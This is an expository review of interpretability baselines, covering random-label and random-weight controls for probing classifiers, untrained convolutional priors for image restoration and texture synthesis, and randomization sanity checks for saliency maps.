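Probes can beat guessing on random vectors only if each word always gets the same vector. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, trained probes for the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues on random vectors chosen independently of the sentence. The probes scored about 0.50 on every task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

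Earlier work had found that parts of speech are easier to read from the first layer of a translation model than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in the untrained LSTM, where accuracy was 93.7% at the first layer and 90.5% at the second, so the order need not come from training on translation. Encoders trained only to reproduce their input never got above 93.1%, which shows that a trained network can score below an untrained one.

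### Random labels as a control

Probe results depend on the amount of probe data, so researchers wanted a way to tell when a probe is memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "cat" is randomly tagged as a verb, it is tagged as a verb in both the training text and the test text. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

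A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two LSTM layers on top of word vectors computed from spelling. At the first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random tags right:

97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did no better on real tags, but it memorized far more of the random ones:

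97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The second probe could have scored highly on almost any labelling that depends on the word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy on the real task at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, made little difference.

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's trained word vectors. They credit Zhang and Bowman, together with John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), with showing that this is a strong baseline. The structural probe looks for a linear map under which the distance between two word vectors matches the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree, and a random LSTM gives it word order and word identity without any learned grammar. With the linear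 part-of-speech probe, Hewitt and Liang obtained:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer scores 0.3 points higher than random weights on tagging accuracy and almost 11 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that a word's identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe that still tags well must rely on something closer to grammar. The accuracy gap is larger when the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a task that depends more on sentence structure. The untrained LSTM reached 79.9% on this task, and ELMo's first layer reached 89.7%.

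The same table shows a limit of selectivity. A linear probe has a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained LSTM, because the word vectors fed into it already encode parts of speech. High selectivity shows that real labels are easier to read than arbitrary ones, but it doesn't show which part of the network made them easier to read. Control accuracy also depends on the representation as well as the probe, since the same linear probe scores 75.7% on one representation and 65.2% on another.

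*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its method uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier and reaches 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. The method would rank worst among those compared if judged by selectivity, but it ranks best on the paper's other tests. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone.

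### Counting bits instead of errors

Zhang and Bowman distinguished trained from untrained networks by giving the probe less data, and Hewitt and Liang distinguished real from random labels by using a smaller probe. Voita and Titov (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that both groups were indirectly measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They propose measuring that effort directly, in bits.

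Suppose Alice has the network's vectors and the correct labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. Without a model, each of 45 possible labels has probability 1/45 and takes 5.5 bits. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 reduces this to 0.014 bits. But Bob doesn't have the model, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

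One way to do this, the online code, has Alice send the first t₁ labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For K possible labels the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns the pattern early makes most of the later blocks cheap. A second method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights explicitly, and gives similar results.

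Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and the control task. Sending all 950,000 training labels without a model takes about 5,100 kilobits. With the probe, which had two hidden layers, the online code needed:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
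| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At the second layer, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by eight points, while the random tags take more than six times as many bits. The word vectors in the first row contain no context, which suits the random tags, and the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The code for the random tags is still longer because the probe had to memorize them word by word, whereas it could learn the patterns in the real tags from fewer examples. These results also held across ten probe sizes, so a researcher using description length has less need to search for a suitably weak probe.

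### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a representation R and a property T, which is the amount by which seeing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

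H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. A probe's average cost in bits per label, H_q, can't be lower than H(T | R), so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q

This bound gets closer to the actual value as the probe's probabilities get closer to the true ones. Restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", since a probe can learn the task from a representation only if the representation contains the relevant information.

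They accept that a score needs a baseline. Theirs removes context from the representation by mapping each vector back to its word and then to an ordinary word embedding, and they report how much more information the original representation has. They tested BERT against such embeddings in eleven languages, and its estimates for parts of speech were higher in only five. For grammatical relations between words, its estimates were higher in all the languages they analysed, but by at most 12%. They conclude that part-of-speech tagging isn't a very informative probing task, which fits the 90% that Zhang and Bowman's lookup table achieved. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) adds that scrambling the labels and replacing the representation are equivalent controls, as long as the control is randomized.

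This objection is mathematically sound, but it makes mutual information a poor measure of what training does. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does, provided that different sentences never give identical vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that untrained transformers also meet this condition, so an ideal probe would find the same information in them as in trained ones. Mutual information does not capture the differences that the other studies measured, which are in how much data or how large a probe it takes to extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the need for a formal definition of "ease of extraction", and description length is one candidate.

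### Probes on current language models

Researchers still use these controls, mostly with altered labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each word a random part-of-speech tag, as Hewitt and Liang did, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes use hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether patching a state into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can score well on it by detecting position. Another shuffles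 the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore does not explain all of their success.

Such margins can't be used to calculate the gap between trained and untrained models, because both sides of the comparison use the same trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, states that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Hewitt and Liang's results with an untrained LSTM suggest that the encoded property may come from the embeddings. The gaps of three to eight points reported in 2018 don't carry over to today's models, because they came from LSTMs with about a thousand units per layer,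 and the gap changes with the architecture, the property and the amount of probe data.

### Othello-GPT

A random baseline can also make a probing result more convincing. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello, given only the earlier moves, such as "C4". Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

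The team wanted to know whether the model kept track of the board, which it had never seen. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations, and ran the same probes on a version of the model with random weights. A second trained model had learned from about 110,000 championship games. The table gives the lowest error rate at any of the eight layers:

| Model | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
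|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%. A linear probe lowers this to 20.4% on the trained model, but it achieves about three quarters of that improvement on the random network. Li and colleagues therefore treated the linear result as weak.

The random network's score is close to what a probe would get by detecting which squares are occupied and guessing the colours at random. A square that receives a disc never becomes empty again, so occupancy can be read almost directly from the list of moves, which a random network preserves. The colour, however, depends on every later flip. A probe that guessed colours this way would be wrong on half of the occupied 47%, or about 23.5% of squares, and the random network's probes do slightly worse.

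Adding a hidden layer to the probe lowers its error to 1.7% on the trained model but leaves it at 25.4% on the random one. Both probes have the same size and labels, so neither the list of moves nor the probe's fitting power can explain the difference. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a strong enough probe could, in principle, compute the board from the moves that the random network preserves. This probe could not, so the trained network must have learned most of that computation during training.

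The gap supports the claim that Othello-GPT learned to compute the board state. To test whether the model uses that board state to choose moves, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, let the model continue from there, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They found that they could control the predictions by changing the board representation.

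The weak linear result depended on the labels. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe recovers the board state accurately if its labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Converting these labels to black and white requires an XOR of the disc's owner and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute.

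## Untrained convolutional networks that restore images and generate textures

Convolutional networks can remove noise from photographs, fill in missing pixels and help generate convincing textures without being trained on a dataset. Interpretability researchers often use a network to generate images in order to see what it represents, so they need to know how much of each image comes from the architecture alone.

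### Restoring an image without a training set

A generator is a network that turns an array of numbers z into an image. Developers usually train one on many pictures. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, instead fitted a convolutional generator to a single damaged picture x₀:

1. Fill z with random noise and keep it fixed.
2. Draw the generator's weights θ at random.
3. Compute the generator's output f_θ(z) and compare it with x₀.
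4. Change the weights slightly by gradient descent to reduce the difference.
5. Repeat the last two steps a chosen number of times, then take the output as the restored image.

To remove noise, they minimize the squared difference over all pixels:

‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

Filling in missing pixels, known as inpainting, uses a mask m that is 1 at known pixels and 0 at missing ones. With ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the objective becomes

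‖(f_θ(z) − x₀) ⊙ m‖²

The missing pixels have no effect on this objective, so gradient descent directly on the pixels would leave the missing ones at their starting values. But each filter in the generator affects the whole image, so fitting the known pixels also changes the missing ones.

"Untrained" has a looser meaning here than in the rest of this subject. It means that the network has no training set, although the procedure adjusts the default generator's roughly two million weights over thousands of steps. The network's only information about pictures comes from the damaged image and from the architecture, which serves as a prior, an assumption about what images tend to look like.

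Ulyanov and colleagues measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. Each extra 3 decibels roughly halves the mean squared error. They took their test images from standard sets:

| Task | Rival without a training set | Deep image prior | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | 31.42 (CBM3D) | 31.00 | not reported |
| Filling in a random half of the pixels | 31.19 (convolutional sparse coding) | 33.48 | not reported |
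| Enlarging four times | 26.05 (bicubic interpolation) | 27.00 | 28.13 (LapSRN) |
| Enlarging eight times | 23.09 (bicubic interpolation) | 24.15 | 24.35 (LapSRN) |

The noisy images start at about 20 decibels, and the generator reaches 31.00 by averaging outputs from many steps and two runs. A single output after 1,800 steps scores 29.22. CBM3D, which cleans an image by combining similar patches from within it, does slightly better than the generator's averaged result. When enlarging images fourfold, the generator achieves 46% of LapSRN's gain over bicubic interpolation, and at eightfold it achieves 84%. It takes several minutes per image, and the team expects a network trained for a particular task to do better and run much faster.

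### Why the picture appears before the noise

A generator with this many weights can reproduce almost any image, including pure noise. Ulyanov and colleagues compared how quickly it fits a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and white noise. It fitted the photograph and the noisy photograph much faster than the other two. Shuffling keeps every pixel value, so the slowdown must come from the arrangement of the pixels. When they fitted the generator to a heavily compressed JPEG, the output after 2,400 steps lacked most of the blocky compression artefacts, but they had returned by step 50,000.

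*The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) attributes this order to the network's spectral bias, a tendency to fit low frequencies before high ones. Low frequencies are an image's broad, gradual changes, and high frequencies are its fine detail. Most of a photograph's energy is in the low frequencies, whereas white noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so the network reproduces most of the photograph before much of the noise.

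One test used a signal made of two waves, one with 5 cycles and one with 50. A convolutional network fitted the slow wave after 45 steps and the fast one after 151. With fully connected layers instead of convolutions, the errors for both waves fell at the same rate. On noisy photographs, the best output of the convolutional generator averaged 27.47 decibels, compared with 20.54 for a fully connected one. A network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates also has a spectral bias, and it reached 27.58 decibels without any convolutions. Denoising therefore seems to depend on the order in which a network fits frequencies, and convolution is only one way to get that order.

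The explanation also predicts that restoration will fail when the noise is lower in frequency than the picture's detail. Chakrabarty and Maji added low-frequency noise to pictures with a lot of fine detail. After 20 steps the generator had fitted the noise but not the detail, and after 500 it had fitted both, so the clean picture never appeared. The 2021 paper *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* finds that networks also fit low frequencies before high ones in denoising, JPEG repair and inpainting.

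Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, derived the order mathematically for a very wide two-layer generator. Split the target image into wave patterns, and let σᵢ be how strongly changes in the weights affect the i-th pattern in the output. With step size η, the fraction of that pattern which the generator has fitted after τ steps is approximately

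1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)^τ

If ησᵢ² is 0.05 for a broad pattern and 0.0005 for a fine one, the generator fits 99% of the broad pattern and 5% of the fine one in 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, it has fitted 99% of the fine pattern too.

Noise has equal energy in all n patterns, so if the clean image consists only of the p lowest-frequency ones, a generator that has fitted just those p has also fitted about p/n of the noise energy. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi proved that stopping at the right step achieves an error of this order if σᵢ falls sharply after the p-th pattern. The proof doesn't cover realistic deep generators, but in a four-layer network they found that the patterns fitted fastest were still close to low-frequency waves.

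### Which part of the architecture matters

Generators often process an image at low resolution and then enlarge it, a step called upsampling. Upsampling usually computes new pixels as averages of their neighbours, which smooths the image. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi attribute most of the denoising effect to this fixed averaging. Generators that used only fixed averaging filters fitted a natural image much faster than noise. Generators with trainable filters fitted the image only slightly faster, and the difference disappeared as the network grew. On 100 ImageNet photographs, their fixed-filter generator scored 28.08 decibels, compared with 25.76 for the deep image prior and 25.52 for BM3D, the method behind CBM3D.

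Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, give another reason to credit upsampling. They calculated that, before any fitting, a convolutional generator's output approaches a Gaussian process as its number of channels grows without limit. The result is a random image whose statistics depend only on how strongly pixels correlate at each distance from one another. For a ReLU network, Cho and Saul's kernel formula gives this correlation when applied to two pixels of one image instead of two separate inputs.

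In white noise, different pixels have a correlation of zero. Under the formula, one layer raises it to 0.32 for every pair of pixels. Random convolutions therefore don't make neighbouring pixels more alike than distant ones in this limit. Upsampling does, because it interpolates between nearby values. Cheng and colleagues found longer-range correlations in networks with upsampling, even when the input was white noise.

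They also filled in missing pixels using the Gaussian process without a network. As they increased the number of channels in a small generator from 16 to 512, its results approached those of the Gaussian process. For this small network, the architecture's correlation formula accounts for most of the restoration quality.

Other design choices also have large effects, and the best design depends on the task. On a benchmark of real camera noise, Ulyanov and colleagues obtained 41.95 decibels with their usual generator, 35.05 with a U-Net and 31.95 with a ResNet. They suspect that the U-Net's wide skip connections, which carry information past intermediate layers, let it fit noise too quickly, while the ResNet fits everything too slowly. Deeper generators were better at filling large holes, but skip connections made the results worse.

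### Stopping in time

The number of steps also matters, and without the clean image, you can't tell when the output is closest to it. Cheng and colleagues addressed this by adding random noise to each weight update and averaging many of the resulting images. This method scored 30.81 decibels on the nine standard denoising images without early stopping. Their best early-stopped version scored 30.33, even though they chose its stopping point with access to the clean images.

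Deciding when to stop training is still a problem for the original method. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* that two independently noisy copies of an image are enough to find a nearly optimal stopping point. The second copy's noise is independent of the noise that the generator is fitting, so on average the output's squared error against that copy is its error against the clean image plus a constant. Both errors are therefore lowest at about the same step. In tests on photographs and medical images, their methods beat earlier stopping rules without needing an accurate estimate of the noise level.

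Untrained priors remain useful where clean training data are scarce. *Revolutionizing Diffusion MRI Microstructure Mapping via Global Inversion* (2026) uses them to estimate tissue properties from brain scans, partly because they need no training data. *Net2Net* (2025) combines an untrained network with a pre-trained one to remove real-world noise. But the survey *On the Dataless Training of Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the deep image prior as slow and prone to overfitting, and *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia* (2025) notes that researchers still largely lack a theoretical understanding of when neural networks recover the true image.

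### Textures from random filters

In texture synthesis, the weights stay fixed and gradient descent changes the pixels. A texture is a pattern such as pebbles or brickwork that looks similar throughout. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), by Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge, describes a texture by which of a network's features tend to occur together. If F_im is the activation of feature i at position m, and there are M positions, then

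G_ij = (1/M) Σ F_im · F_jm, summed over m

The table of these numbers is called a Gram matrix. Its entry G_ij is large when features i and j are strongly active in the same places, but averaging over positions discards where those places are. To make a new sample of the texture, the method starts with a noise image and changes its pixels until its Gram matrices match those of the original.

Gatys and colleagues generated textures using VGG, a 19-layer network trained to recognize objects, and reported that random weights failed. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel, Gatys and Bethge (2016) overturned that result in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, obtaining good textures from a single layer of random filters. They suspect that the optimizer stopped too early in the original experiment, and they multiplied the objective by ten million to prevent this in their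 own.

They first checked whether the random layer's Gram matrices distinguish textures, using ten patches from each of ten textures. The matrices were similar within a texture but not across textures. The separation was about as clear as with trained VGG, whereas raw pixel values did not separate the textures.

Random filters generated textures at least as well as filters derived from natural images. The best random model used eight filter sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels across, with 128 filters of each size. On regular patterns such as brick walls and grids, its samples sometimes looked better than those from VGG.

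The team judged the images by eye, and the random model's samples varied less than VGG's. In a few trials with deeper random networks, the procedure reproduced the original image exactly. With 1,024 features, a Gram matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, while a colour patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values. An image that matches the whole matrix may therefore have to nearly copy the original, which may explain the quality of some of the random model's sharpest results.

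*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses Gram matrices to generate textures, and takes the results as a sign that feature statistics matter for representing texture. The random-filter experiments support this view, but they also show that a network can produce useful statistics without learning its features.

### Reconstructing pictures from random activations

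Researchers can also test what a layer preserves by reconstructing a picture from its activations. They record the activations F(x₀) for a picture x₀, start from a noise image x and change its pixels to minimize

‖F(x) − F(x₀)‖²

He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, reconstructed images from the layers of trained and random versions of VGG. The random version gave clearer pictures, especially from deep layers. From the first convolutional layer of the fifth block, 100 steps on the random network gave a better picture than 2,000 steps on the trained one. From the trained network's last pooling layer, the method rarely recovered even outlines.

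For each layer of their main network, they drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed one picture of a monkey, so the network was not entirely random. However, in a comparison on another picture, random networks without this selection also had lower reconstruction error than the trained network.

Training probably makes reconstruction harder because a network can recognize objects without keeping every detail. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) proposes this explanation after getting a similar result with a different method, which trains a second network to turn activations back into pictures. The second network learned faster and produced better pictures when the activations came from a random network than when they came from a trained one. Conneau and colleagues' untrained sentence encoder likewise preserved word identity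 better than their encoder trained to translate. A sharp reconstruction is therefore evidence that a layer preserves the picture, but not that the network has learned to represent its contents.

He and colleagues also used their random network to generate textures and to transfer the style of paintings to photographs, with results close to those from trained VGG. They conclude that if a visualization works equally well on an untrained network, it explains the architecture rather than the training.

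### How far this applies to feature visualization

Feature visualization searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, such as a classifier's output for "goose". Maximizing the activation directly often produces unnatural, noisy images, so researchers add a prior that favours natural-looking ones. Ulyanov and colleagues used an untrained generator as the prior and adjusted its weights so that its output strongly activated the unit.

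For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the untrained generator gave more natural and recognizable images of classes such as black swan and cheeseburger than a simpler prior that penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. For VGG-16 the benefit was less clear. Both priors were applied to the same trained classifier, so any difference in how natural the images look comes from the prior. A realistic surface or smooth outline in such an image is therefore weak evidence about what the classifier learned.

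The shape of a swan is better evidence of what the classifier has learned, because the generator starts with random weights and is never trained on photographs of swans, so the shape has to come from the classifier. A learned prior makes this inference less secure, because it can add content from its own training pictures. When Ulyanov and colleagues reconstructed images from AlexNet's activations, a network trained for the task tended to produce blurry, average-looking results, while the untrained generator often kept the picture recognizable, even from deep layers.

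A clean, regular visualization of a unit in an early layer may show nothing learned. Saxe and colleagues proved that the input that most strongly activates a pooled random filter is close to a striped pattern, so stripes alone don't show that training produced an edge detector. For deeper units, a direct control would be the same visualization run on a classifier with random weights, with the same generator and number of steps. Neither Ulyanov and colleagues nor He and colleagues did this, so their experiments don't show how much of the texture and repeated detail in such images would appear without a trained classifier.

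## Saliency maps that survive randomized weights

A random-weights control for saliency maps has existed since 2018. A saliency map should show which pixels a trained classifier relied on, so replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers should change the map. With some popular methods, the map changed very little because those methods largely redraw the input image.

### The test and its results

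Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods based on the gradient, the class score's sensitivity to each pixel. The table describes six of them and how their maps responded to random weights:

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient at each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes |
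| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | Signs change, outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient as the image fades in from a blank, then multiplies by the input | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

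The team used the Inception v3 classifier for ImageNet photographs. In cascading randomization, they randomized the weights of the output layer, then also those of the block below, and continued down to the input in 17 steps. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others trained, to see which layers a map depends on. The two procedures gave similar results on Inception v3 and on smaller networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

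The team used four measures to compare each new map with the original. The first two are rank correlations, which measure whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. One uses signed values, since a pixel can count for or against a class, and the other uses absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. All four were close to zero when the team compared real maps with pure noise.

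For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the similarity measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the team randomized the top layers. The other measures still showed some resemblance to the original maps, and a viewer could make out the photographed bird in the maps even after the team had randomized several blocks.

In the most striking example, the team applied guided backpropagation to a child's X-ray, using a network trained to estimate age from bones and a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A bug may have exaggerated this match. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that an error in the 2018 code kept guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers changed. Their own implementation still gave very similar maps after they randomized the output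 layers and some of the convolutional layers.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned a lot about its training images but nothing about how digits relate to their correct labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Integrated gradients also kept the digit's shape, and the team warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

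### Why the image shows through

Two of the methods produce outlines because they multiply by the input. The background of an MNIST image is zero, so the product is zero there too, and the digit stands out even if the gradient is noise. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that the multiplier puts the input's structure into the map regardless of the model's parameters, and that the conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

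Convolution can add edges without any such multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3×3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ a(i + k, j + l) · w(k, l), summed over k and l from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a uniform region all nine positions are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs from its surroundings and the edge appears in the map.

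Guided backpropagation goes further and recovers the picture. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this approximately for a network with one layer of many random filters, a ReLU and a random linear layer that produces the class scores. Let y be a small patch of the image. The filters that respond to it are those with wᵢ · y > 0, about half of the total. They point in many directions, but all of them lean towards y, so their average is a scaled copy of the patch:

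average of wᵢ = c · √(2/π) · y / ‖y‖

where c is the standard deviation of the weights. The linear layer gives each of these filters a random weight. The ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative weights, which cancel on average and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative ones, so the copies of y add up instead of cancelling. Over all patches, the result is an approximate copy of the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

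The map copies the image well only if the network has enough filters for the size of the patch each one covers. Nie and colleagues got a recognizable cat with 256 filters that each covered 7×7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise, because each unit took all 150,528 numbers in the image as input. Even with the image reduced to 64×64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than a convolutional layer with 64 filters. The small filters are therefore part of the reason the maps look so clear.

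Training does affect these maps, mainly through the convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more of the background disappeared from the map. Also loading the fully connected layers, which turn the features into a class, made almost no difference. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the trained network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

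Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score down through the network and divides each unit's share among the units below it. A common variant counts only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two units, and the rule sends 70% of the first unit's share to the first unit below and 30% to the second. It divides the second unit's share 40/60. Three layers down, the division is 58/42 if the whole score starts on the first unit and 56/44 if it starts on the second. After ten layers, the choice of starting unit changes the division by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

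They proved that long products of non-negative matrices behave this way under mild conditions. Whatever values enter at the top of the network, the values that come out at the bottom have nearly the same proportions, so the last layers can change little besides the map's overall scale. Seven of the eight modified backpropagation methods they examined were insensitive to the later layers in this way. The exception, DeepLIFT, lets positive and negative contributions mix, and it failed too when they removed the mixing. On VGG-16, the affected methods produced maps for the correct class and a random class with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

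*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such maps show the input information a network uses to make its decision, rather than how much each input matters. This would give the maps a legitimate use, but a narrower one than explaining why the network chose one class over another.

### Whether the task hides the difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that MNIST and ImageNet make the test too easy to fail. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network preserves its input, its map may highlight the digit, as a correct map of the trained network should. The two maps then match even if the method is sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher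 tests.

They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from the picture's outline. In one task, each input showed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph that came from a fixed group of classes. On a ResNet-18 trained to about 77% accuracy, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while on a random network it highlighted both photographs. In another task, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Its guided backpropagation maps of ordinary digits also differed clearly from those of a random network.

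These examples refute the claim that training has no effect on guided backpropagation, but they are consistent with the image-recovery account, in which trained convolutional filters can remove parts of the picture. A network trained on a task that depends only on the espresso can learn filters that suppress the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye and replaced the whole network, so their experiments don't test the narrower finding that the map doesn't depend on the last layers. They conclude that a test which both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation can pass may be too weak a basis for choosing between them.

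### What top-down randomization leaves in place

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two tests that disagree about which saliency methods are better. The first test replaces the 30 image regions ranked highest in a map with blurred copies, one after another, and measures how far the network's score falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation does much worse than these three on the weight-randomization test.

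Part of the conflict comes from SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor small, so a method that produced new noise every time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they gain an advantage over smoother maps that is unrelated to how well they describe the network.

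The other part comes from what the procedure leaves intact. Randomizing from the top down keeps the trained lower layers until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no random layer above them can respond to it either, and a correct map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose ten channels are at least ten times as active as ten others, and a unit with random weights sums them all. If the strong channels' total contribution is positive, the weak channels' total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Networks with skip connections change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones, so a nearly unchanged map accurately reflected how little the network had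 changed.

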